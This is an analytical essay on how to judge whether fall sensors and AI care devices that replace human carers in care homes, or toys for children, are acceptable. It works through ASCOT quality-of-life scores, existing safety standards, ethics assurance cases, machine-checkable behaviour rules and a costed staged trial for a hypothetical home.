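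The formula also covers harms that affect only some people, by multiplying the chance of each harm by its severity. If one resident in ten becomes badly isolated, and that is a fifth as bad as an injury, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per resident, equivalent to 2 injuries per 100 residents. This cancels the whole benefit in the home with 5 injuries per 100 residents.

The loss *L* in the rule is a net loss, so it also counts improvements. If residents sleep better because nobody opens the door, and they value the better sleep more than the visit, *L* is negative and the system is worth having even if it prevents no injuries.

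Health economists score quality of life on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. According to *Quality of life after fragility fracture in the Russian Federation*, patients lost an average of 0.5 in the 18 months after a hip fracture, equivalent to half a year of full health. One fiftieth of such an injury is therefore a loss of 0.01. On a similar scale, *Loss of health related quality of life following low-trauma fractures*, a Canadian study, gives 0.03 as the smallest difference that matters clinically. So a drop in quality of life that doctors would consider too small to matter in any one resident could outweigh the injuries avoided if it affected every resident for a year.

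The Russian patients were aged 50 or over, so the figure may be too low for frail people in care homes. Gerasimaviciute and colleagues found that 40.5% of residents who broke a bone died within a year, though many would have died anyway. Even if each injury avoided were worth a full year of perfect health, the limit would be only 0.02.

### A worked example with eight outcomes

To estimate the loss, a home needs a measure that covers more than injuries. One option is the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), a questionnaire for people who receive social care. Respondents choose one of four levels in each of eight domains, and each level has a weight. *Outcomes of social care for adults* (Netten, Burge and colleagues, 2012) derived the weights from the preferences of 1,000 members of the public. The *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit SCT4 (ASCOT-SCT4) Guidance* (Towers, Towers and colleagues,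 2026) still uses them.

| Domain | Ideal | Adequate | Some needs | High needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over daily life | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.541 | 0.000 |
| Personal cleanliness and comfort | 0.911 | 0.789 | 0.265 | 0.195 |
| Food and drink | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.294 | 0.184 |
| Personal safety | 0.880 | 0.452 | 0.298 | 0.114 |
| Social participation and involvement | 0.873 | 0.748 | 0.497 | 0.241 |
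| Occupation | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.567 | 0.170 |
| Accommodation cleanliness and comfort | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.374 | 0.288 |
| Dignity | 0.847 | 0.637 | 0.295 | 0.263 |

The score is

0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

An ideal life scores 1.00, and a score of 0 means that the public considers the person's situation as bad as being dead.

Take a resident whose life is adequate in every domain. Her weights add up to 6.027, which gives a score of 0.76. The home then installs a bed sensor and removes a night carer. She now feels as safe as she wants, which adds 0.428. Staff keep leading her back to bed, so her control over daily life drops one level and she loses 0.378. She also has less social contact than she needs, which costs another 0.251. The new sum is 5.826, and

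0.203 × 5.826 − 0.466 ≈ 0.72

She is worse off by 0.04. The safety gain would have made up for the loss of control alone, but only just.

The result depends heavily on where she starts:

| Safety before | Control and social participation before | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | −0.041 |
| Adequate | Ideal | +0.045 |
| Some needs | Adequate | −0.096 |

Someone with as much control and company as she wants can lose a little of each without suffering much. More surprisingly, going from feeling unsafe to adequately safe adds only 0.154 (bottom row), about a third as much as going from adequately safe to as safe as one wants. A sensor may therefore produce a smaller gain in score by reassuring a frightened resident a little than by removing a fairly confident resident's last worries.

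Safety in ASCOT means feeling safe, including freedom from the fear of falling, so a resident's answer might not change even if the home's injury rate fell by 40%. Suppose it doesn't change, and the injuries avoided are worth 0.01 per resident, as in the hip-fracture calculation. Going from adequate social contact to too little lowers a resident's ASCOT score by 0.051, so the system would do more harm than good if more than about one resident in five had that drop in contact. This is a rough estimate, because ASCOT and the fracture studies use different scales, and Netten and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

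A home shouldn't read much into a change of 0.04 in one person's score. When Netten and colleagues questioned people a second time, the scores had a reliability of 0.68, below their target of 0.8. Given the spread of scores they found among service users, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to detect an average difference of 0.04.

### Whose gain and whose loss?

An average can hide the fact that some residents gain while others lose. Suppose half the residents of a home match the top row of the last table and half match the middle row. The first group loses 0.041 each and the second gains 0.045, so the average rises by 0.002. An evaluator would report that the system made no difference, when it had helped the people who already had the most control and company at the expense of the rest. Publishing how many residents gained and lost would reveal this and take almost no extra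 work.

The weights have a similar problem, since they don't describe any particular person's preferences. Japan and Austria have derived their own weights because preferences may differ between countries. Netten and colleagues found no substantive difference between the preferences of service users and the general public, but they mostly could not include people with cognitive impairments, who would have struggled with the interviews. Nearly half of the care home residents studied by Gerasimaviciute and colleagues had dementia.

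Relatives have separate interests. Family carers have their own version of ASCOT, and *What's important when caring for a loved one?*, a survey of 1,001 Austrians, found that people placed especially high value on carers having space and time to be themselves. A sensor might free a daughter's evenings but leave her mother without her company. Neither version of ASCOT has weights for deciding how much the daughter's gain should count against her mother's loss.

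If the device is in one resident's room, she can often settle the matter by accepting or refusing it. But all the residents share a night roster, so they can't each choose their own. The objection still applies to staffing decisions, and the home has to decide whose loss matters more.

### Losses that no gain should buy

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one part of life make up for any loss in another. On ASCOT, a resident with no control over her daily life and an ideal score in every other domain gets 0.80, while a resident whose life is adequate in every domain, including control, gets 0.76. The first combination is unlikely, because someone with no control can hardly spend her time as she wants. But even if it occurred, many people would reject the ranking, because they think nobody should lose all control over her life in exchange for better meals and a cleaner room.

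Some people refuse such trades on principle, and the method behind the scores handles their answers badly. Netten and colleagues asked people how many years in an ideal state would be as good as ten years in a worse one. Someone who won't give up any years of life for ethical or religious reasons always answers ten. The researchers reasonably kept these answers, but ten also means that the worse state is as good as the ideal one, so the average counts a refusal to trade as a judgment that the worse state involves no loss.

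The alternative is a floor, a level below which no resident may fall, however much the average improves. Netten and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their measure to enforce minimum standards. A floor might require, for example, that no machine leaves a resident with high needs in control or social participation.

An absolute floor can also lead to bad decisions. It would forbid a system that saved ten lives but left one resident isolated, and an understaffed home might be unable to meet the floors for both safety and company for every resident. These are good reasons to base floors on things a home can nearly always provide, such as a daily conversation with a person and somebody who comes when a resident calls. Providing these things costs money but rarely conflicts with saving lives. Among systems that meet these floors, adding up gains and losses is still the best way to choose.

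### The cost of waiting for evidence

Defenders of monitoring can fairly say that people get hurt while researchers collect data. Gerasimaviciute and colleagues put the number of people in English care homes at about 419,000. At the rate they found, those residents would have about 11,900 hip fractures a year. If sensors in every care home really cut hip fractures by 40%, each year of delay would mean about 4,800 avoidable fractures.

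That calculation assumes the effect is real, which the uncontrolled pilots can't establish. When Shorr's team encouraged hospital units to use bed alarms, falls did not decrease. Economists use value-of-information analysis to weigh the cost of a delay against the chance that new evidence would change the decision. *Determining the cost-effectiveness requirements of an exoskeleton preventing second hip fractures* applies this method to a wearable device for older people.

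Suppose a system has an 80% chance of giving a group of homes 10 units of well-being a year and a 20% chance of taking away 30, and that one year of research would show whether it helps or harms them. The homes plan ten years ahead.

| Policy | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now and never check | 20 |
| Wait a year for the research, then decide | 72 |
| Adopt now, do the research, and stop if it is harmful | 74 |

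Adopting without checking gains an expected 2 units a year (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) for ten years. Waiting for the check gives up the first year's gain but avoids nine years of possible harm. Adopting while checking does slightly better than waiting, but only if the homes can reverse the decision. A home can switch off a sensor in a minute, but it may need months to replace an experienced night carer who has found another job.

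The Swedish trial managed the risk in a similar way. Half the women got AI-supported reading from the start, and researchers analysed the first 80,033 participants to check that detection had not declined. The full results on cancers between screenings were not available until January 2026. If the Swedish result applies elsewhere, that wait delayed diagnosis for about 140 of every 100,000 women screened there without AI. Britain is running its own trial, EDITH, which the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, while warning that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

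A care home can avoid most of the downside of waiting for better evidence if it installs the sensors and keeps the night staff. Residents then get the protection at once, and only the saving on wages is delayed. The objection to waiting is stronger where a home can't afford the sensors without that saving, because its residents may suffer falls that the sensors would have prevented. A funder who insists on better evidence before any carer leaves should be prepared to pay for the sensors in the meantime.

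## What a fuller acceptance case would contain

Anyone who insists on better evidence before a machine replaces a carer should be able to say what evidence would be enough. An acceptance case sets this out in writing for one machine in one care setting, and covers benefits, losses, consent and displaced care as well as hazards. It is modelled on the safety case. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* how Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform.

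A safety case has four parts. For a bedroom fall sensor they might be:

- Claim: the sensor is safe enough for night use in this home.
- Argument: it is safe enough if it detects a fall, the alert reaches a carer, and the carer arrives in time.
- Evidence: tests of detection on real residents, a log of alerts, and measured response times.
- Assumptions: three carers are on duty, the wireless network works, and each resident sleeps alone.

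A full safety case breaks the argument into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Engineers write down the assumptions because new facts can overturn any part of the argument. For example, if the manager takes one of the three carers off the roster, the measured response times no longer apply, even though the sensor hasn't changed.

### What the existing rules require

England has two clinical risk standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products, including social care providers. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, document how they do it and appoint a clinical safety officer. They also produce a safety case. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, this sets out the hazards, their possible clinical impact and the controls. A care home could list slow responses to alerts as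 a hazard. But the standards cover clinical harm, so a home can follow them without recording that a resident has lost company.

The standards also have limited legal force. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, though recent legal changes would allow future versions to be binding. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 found gaps in how the standards cover AI and monitoring after installation, and thought compliance checks were too weak. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on improving the standards.

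ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), better known as ISO 13482, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, covering hazards such as batteries, moving parts, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the standard lists no ethical hazards and excludes toys and medical robots. A second edition, which ISO's *Robotics* lists as a final draft, extends the standard to service robots in general but is still about safety.

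The British standard BS 8611 comes closest to covering what a safety metric misses. BSI (2023) says that it includes psychological and social hazards, and BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* gives dehumanisation and over-dependence on robots as examples. It also lists loss of employment, though that affects carers rather than residents. BS 8611 is only guidance, so a care home can't ask suppliers for a certificate. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, nobody could claim to comply with the first edition. The standard's list of hazards is also incomplete. *EHAZOP* (2024) describes a workshop method that, when applied to an assistive robot, revealed ethical hazards missing from BS 8611.

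IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), covers how well assisted-living robots do their jobs and expressly excludes safety. Its criteria include monitoring, reminders, privacy, and audio and video communication, with the aim of helping people live more independently. Someone could use it to check whether a robot handles a video call properly, but not whether the resident's daughter now calls instead of visiting.

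The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of those duties. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which according to CMS include medical devices, machinery and toys. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists employment, education and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, but not everyday care. A bedroom sensor will therefore generally count as high-risk only if it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs outside approval. The Act requires human oversight of the machine, which a carer could provide without visiting anyone.

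| Rule | Autonomy | Relationships | Displaced care |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | No | No | Only if it causes clinical harm |
| ISO 13482 | No | No | No |
| BS 8611 (guidance) | Partly, through deception and over-dependence | Partly, through social hazards | Only as lost jobs |
| IEC 63310 | Partly, through independence and privacy | Only as a communication function | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly, for example by banning AI that harmfully exploits age or disability | No | No |

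A supplier could meet every binding rule in the table without finding out whether residents see fewer people.

### Who could reasonably object?

Porter and colleagues extend the safety case to ethics. Their top claim is that a system is ethically acceptable for a stated use in a stated place, which they take to mean that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to use it. They support this with four smaller claims:

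1. The system benefits the people it affects.
2. It causes them no unjustified harm.
3. It does not unduly limit their autonomy, for instance by deceiving or pressuring them, or by leaving them unable to stop it.
4. The benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.

To test the last claim, assessors list what each group gains and loses. No group may bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for a very small benefit must get compensation. The system must also not entrench existing inequalities. Representatives of the groups then discuss the remaining gains and losses and adjust the plan until they can all accept it.

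Suppose a care home replaces most of its night visits with sensors. Residents who often fall get help sooner, and light sleepers sleep better. But a lonely resident who rarely falls loses the visits and gains almost nothing. Under the rule against one-sided risk, the home would have to either offer her something in return, such as evening company, or change the plan.

The method has had little testing. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary robot taxi service, and they leave open how to measure psychological harm and how much of it is tolerable. The owner of the home might also dominate the discussion. Porter and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that participants imagine not knowing which group they belong to. This may help people who want to be fair, but it won't stop an unfair owner from dominating.

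### A rule for someone on the floor

An acceptance case also needs to specify how the machine should behave. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning principles such as respect for autonomy into rules that software can follow, called SLEEC rules after the five kinds of norm in the title. Each rule specifies what the machine must do when something happens, and may include exceptions. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot still opens them.

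Developers first list what the machine can sense and do. They then write rules with users, lawyers, ethicists and others, check the rules for conflicts, build them into the machine, and verify that it obeys them. Calinescu and colleagues work through this process for a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of its first rules was roughly this:

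*If the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not agree, it must not call during those four minutes.*

The exception protects autonomy, but checking revealed two faults. First, it can conflict with another rule, which requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot must call by the third minute but isn't allowed to call until the fourth. Second, an unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the exception would stop the robot from calling for the person who needs help most.

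The revised rule makes an exception only if the person is responsive and does not agree to the call, and the ban on calling lasts only one minute. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers. Software can also check a design against the rule. In one design, the robot finished fetching ingredients for dinner first, and the check found a sequence of events in which the call came too late.

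The revised rule still protects autonomy only briefly. If a woman is on the floor looking for an earring and tells the robot not to call anyone, after a minute the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. It also doesn't distinguish her from a confused woman with a broken hip who says no. A developer could add another exception, but the robot would need some way to judge whether a person understood her situation, which is hard even for a nurse who knows her.

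Developers can also enforce such rules while a robot is running, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes for a robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. But the rules govern only what the robot does, so they can't keep a night carer on a roster that the robot doesn't write.

### Forty residents and three night carers

A hypothetical care home in England has 40 residents and three night carers, each on a ten-hour shift. The carers look in on every resident four times a night. At five minutes a visit, this takes 800 of their 1,800 minutes. The home wants to install fall sensors and cut the visits to one per resident a night, which would free 600 minutes. That is one carer's shift, so the manager hopes to staff the night with two carers.

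In theory, the two remaining carers would have 1,000 minutes for everything else, the same as three carers have now. But if each resident sets off one alert a night and each alert takes five minutes, the carers lose 200 of those minutes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms per day, staff workload and the time a system takes to recover from faults, which would help the manager check the estimate.

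The acceptance case for this plan contains six claims. The thresholds marked with an asterisk are invented for illustration, and no regulator has set them.

| Claim | Measure | Comparison | Threshold | Who decides | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm falls | Injuries from night-time falls, recorded by a nurse | Similar homes without sensors | At least 20% fewer* | The council's care buyer, after an independent analysis | No reduction after a year*: end the contract |
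| The gain survives fewer checks | Night-time falls, and minutes until help arrives | Homes with sensors and all four visits | At most 20% more falls, and help within 5 minutes* | The council's care buyer, on the same basis | 12 falls in three months*, or a resident left on the floor for 15 minutes*: restore the visits |
| Contact stays above a floor | Minutes of conversation a day | The same home before the change | Ten minutes for every resident who wants it*, and no fall in the average | A committee of residents and relatives | A resident misses the floor three days in a week*: restore the staff hours |
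| Residents can refuse | Refusals, and how quickly staff act on them | Care for residents who accept | Staff honour every refusal the same night | The resident, or a representative from outside the home if she can't decide | Staff ignore a refusal: stop installing sensors and review every consent |
| No group bears only losses | The results above, for each group of residents | The same group before the change | Every group gains something or gets compensation | The committee, with a veto | A group only loses for six months*: change the plan or end it |
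| The service can end without harm | A practice night with the sensors off | An ordinary night before the change | All four visits restart within an hour* | The home's manager | A failed practice night: bring back the third carer |

The home is too small to test the first two claims by itself. Suppose its residents have 24 falls a night-shift year, or six every three months. A 20% increase would be about one more fall in three months, which nobody could distinguish from chance. To show that fewer visits cause no more than a 20% increase, a trial would need about this many falls in each group:

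15.7 / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 470

Recording that many falls would take about 20 such homes in each group a year, or more homes if the same few residents account for many of the falls. The first claim uses injuries instead of falls because sensors detect falls that staff used to miss. In the test of fewer visits, both groups have sensors, so their fall counts are comparable.

The home's own figures are still useful as an alarm. If falls occur independently at the usual rate, 12 or more will happen in only about 2% of three-month periods. If the true rate doubles, there is a slightly better than even chance of 12 or more in the first three months. The alarm would therefore catch most increases that large within six months, but a moderate increase would show up only in the trial. One resident who falls every few nights could also set it off, so the manager should restore the visits first and then look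 for an explanation.

Contact needs to be measured both on average and for each resident. An observer could estimate the average by making 60 rounds at random times over a few weeks, which gives 2,400 observations of the 40 residents. If residents average 30 minutes of conversation in a 14-hour day, the estimate will be accurate to within about 6 minutes. But 60 observations of one resident would find her talking only about twice, so carers also need to log a daily conversation with each resident. The observer's rounds can then be used to check the log.

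The manager may not have expected refusals to reduce the staff time the plan frees. Each resident who refuses the sensor keeps all four visits, which take 15 more minutes of staff time than the new routine. If ten refuse, the plan frees 450 minutes instead of 600, and the home still needs the third carer's shift. The home therefore has a reason to discourage refusals, and if none of the 40 residents refuses, the committee should find out how staff asked them.

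Staff also disagree about when observation is justified. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study of a dilemma in which an older person asks a fall-monitoring robot to stop filming in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted to respect the request out of concern for the person's dignity, but caregivers regarded the filming as necessary for their work, even if it somewhat compromised dignity and autonomy. If staff made the decision, a resident's right to refuse could depend on who was on duty.

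The last claim is the easiest to neglect while everything works. If the sensors fail with two carers on duty, four visits to each resident would take 800 of their 1,200 minutes and leave 400 for everything else, compared with 1,000 before. The home needs somebody on call who can come in that night, and a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before ending the service. The case should also cover the supplier's finances, given what happened to the children who lost Moxie.

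### Adding first and removing later

The home can make the change in stages so that each stage tests one thing:

1. For three months, staff keep the present routine and record falls, injuries and conversation.
2. The home adds sensors and keeps all four visits.
3. Residents who agree move to one visit a night, but all three carers stay. Staff spend the time they save with residents, including in the evening.
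4. If the results are good enough, the home tries two carers, with a third on call.

Only the last stage saves wages, and it is also the only one that is hard to reverse. The home may also discover at the third stage that residents benefit more from the spare 600 minutes than the home would from the saved wages.

For the comparison between homes, researchers should randomise the order in which homes reach each stage. In a hospital they would usually randomise whole wards, because patients on a ward share the same staff. If one patient had a sensor and her neighbour did not, time saved on the first might go to the second, and the trial would miss part of the effect. Night carers often cover an entire care home, so researchers should randomise whole homes there. Forty homes could install sensors, for example, and a lottery could choose 20 to cut visits this year while the others wait. A separate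 lottery at the fourth stage would test the effect of losing the carer, which the trial of fewer visits cannot measure.

Each resident keeps the right to refuse even when homes are randomised. Researchers should count everyone in the home, including those who refuse, because a smaller night staff affects all of them.

Someone with no stake in the result should analyse the data. In the Care Quality Commission's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), SQW's review of ward cameras, several studies and interviewees called for independent research. To be independent, the analyst needs all the raw data, a plan written before the results arrive, and the right to publish the results whatever they are; a university affiliation alone is not enough. The supplier can pay into a common fund and comment on errors, but should not choose the analyst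 or approve the paper. The retracted Oxevision cost study fell short on both data access and freedom to publish.

### If the device is for a child

A talking toy would need a different first claim, because an ordinary teddy bear makes no unsuitable remarks and a chatbot toy can at best equal it on that safety metric. The maker has to show some other benefit, such as better language skills after two years than children with an ordinary toy have. The minimum for human contact would be a set amount of conversation with adults, which researchers could measure with day-long recordings.

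Refusal also works differently here, because a three-year-old can't give informed consent and the parent who decides for her may badly need the free half hour. One safeguard is to treat putting the toy down as a refusal, so that the toy never calls the child back. Children who already have little adult company are the most likely to be worse off, so their results should be reported separately. To avoid harm when the service ends, the maker could ensure that the toy still works as a soft toy or storyteller without its servers.

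A family can't run a trial, so the maker would have to do most of the work before sale. A regulator would be able to order the maker to turn off the chatbot afterwards. Where the new state bans apply, researchers would need permission before giving the toys to families.

Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, show how an assessment can change such a product. They applied BS 8611 to an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories, sings, and lets parents watch and speak to their child from elsewhere. They recommended removing this child-minding function because they saw a serious risk that parents would rely on it too much. To limit obsessive play, they suggested that the bear should sometimes need to sleep.

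Another of their solutions is less convincing. They would stop the bear from asking questions such as "why are you sad?" so that it doesn't deceive the child about having feelings. This might work, but it could also produce the kind of evasive answer that Gabbo gave to a sad three-year-old. It might be better to let the toy ask the question and then suggest that the child tell a parent. Researchers would have to test that with children, and Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as excessive trust.

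### Cost, box-ticking and double standards

Care homes could object that they can't afford all this. Keeping the third carer for an extra year would cost much more than the measurements. If each of the 60 observation rounds takes 15 minutes, a set takes 15 hours, and four sets a year cost £900 at an assumed £15 an hour. The carer's 3,650 hours would cost about £55,000, but that money also buys residents a year of care, so counting it as a research cost is misleading. The trial itself would cost more than one home could pay, so councils and suppliers have a reason to share the cost across 40 homes.

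The work should also be proportionate to the risk. NHS England's focus groups widely supported a tiered approach to clinical safety, with stricter requirements where the risk is higher, and the same approach would work here. A woman who buys a fall detector for her own flat needs no acceptance case. A care home that adds sensors and keeps its staff mainly needs evidence that the sensors help, that residents can refuse them, and that staff can cope when the sensors fail. Only a care home that wants to withdraw care needs to establish all six claims.

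Box-ticking is a more serious objection, because a longer form can simply give a manager more boxes to tick. North East London's safety case listed no high-level risks when the trust had hardly used the cameras. Porter and colleagues warn against treating their own method as a checklist, but their warning won't stop a busy manager from doing so. Setting the triggers before anyone sees the results would help more, as would giving some decisions to people who gain nothing from approval. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling a project that cannot meet its rules as a good outcome. A council that has approved 50 acceptance cases and rejected none should suspect that nobody is reading them.

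Even good thresholds can become targets. A carer who must log ten minutes of conversation may log a conversation that never happened, or leave after exactly ten minutes. The observer can catch the first problem on rounds, but not always the second. A minimum helps find neglected residents, but paying staff for reaching it would be a mistake.

Supporters of care-giving AI may also object that human care never has to pass such a test. No home proved in a randomised trial that four visits a night were better than three, and some residents already go days without a proper conversation. The objection is fair, and measuring care for three months before the sensors arrive partly answers it. If the home, with three carers and no sensors, already misses its floor for contact, the sensors aren't the cause. The home has to improve the care it gives now, and sensors that free 600 minutes a night might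 be a good way to do that.

The test would also be unfair if it applied only to machines, because most of it is about removing human care. A home that dismissed a night carer without buying a machine would put its residents at risk in much the same way, so it should also have to show that falls, contact and emergency cover did not get worse. Some extra caution about software is still reasonable, because a faulty update can reach hundreds of homes in one night, whereas a careless carer works in one.
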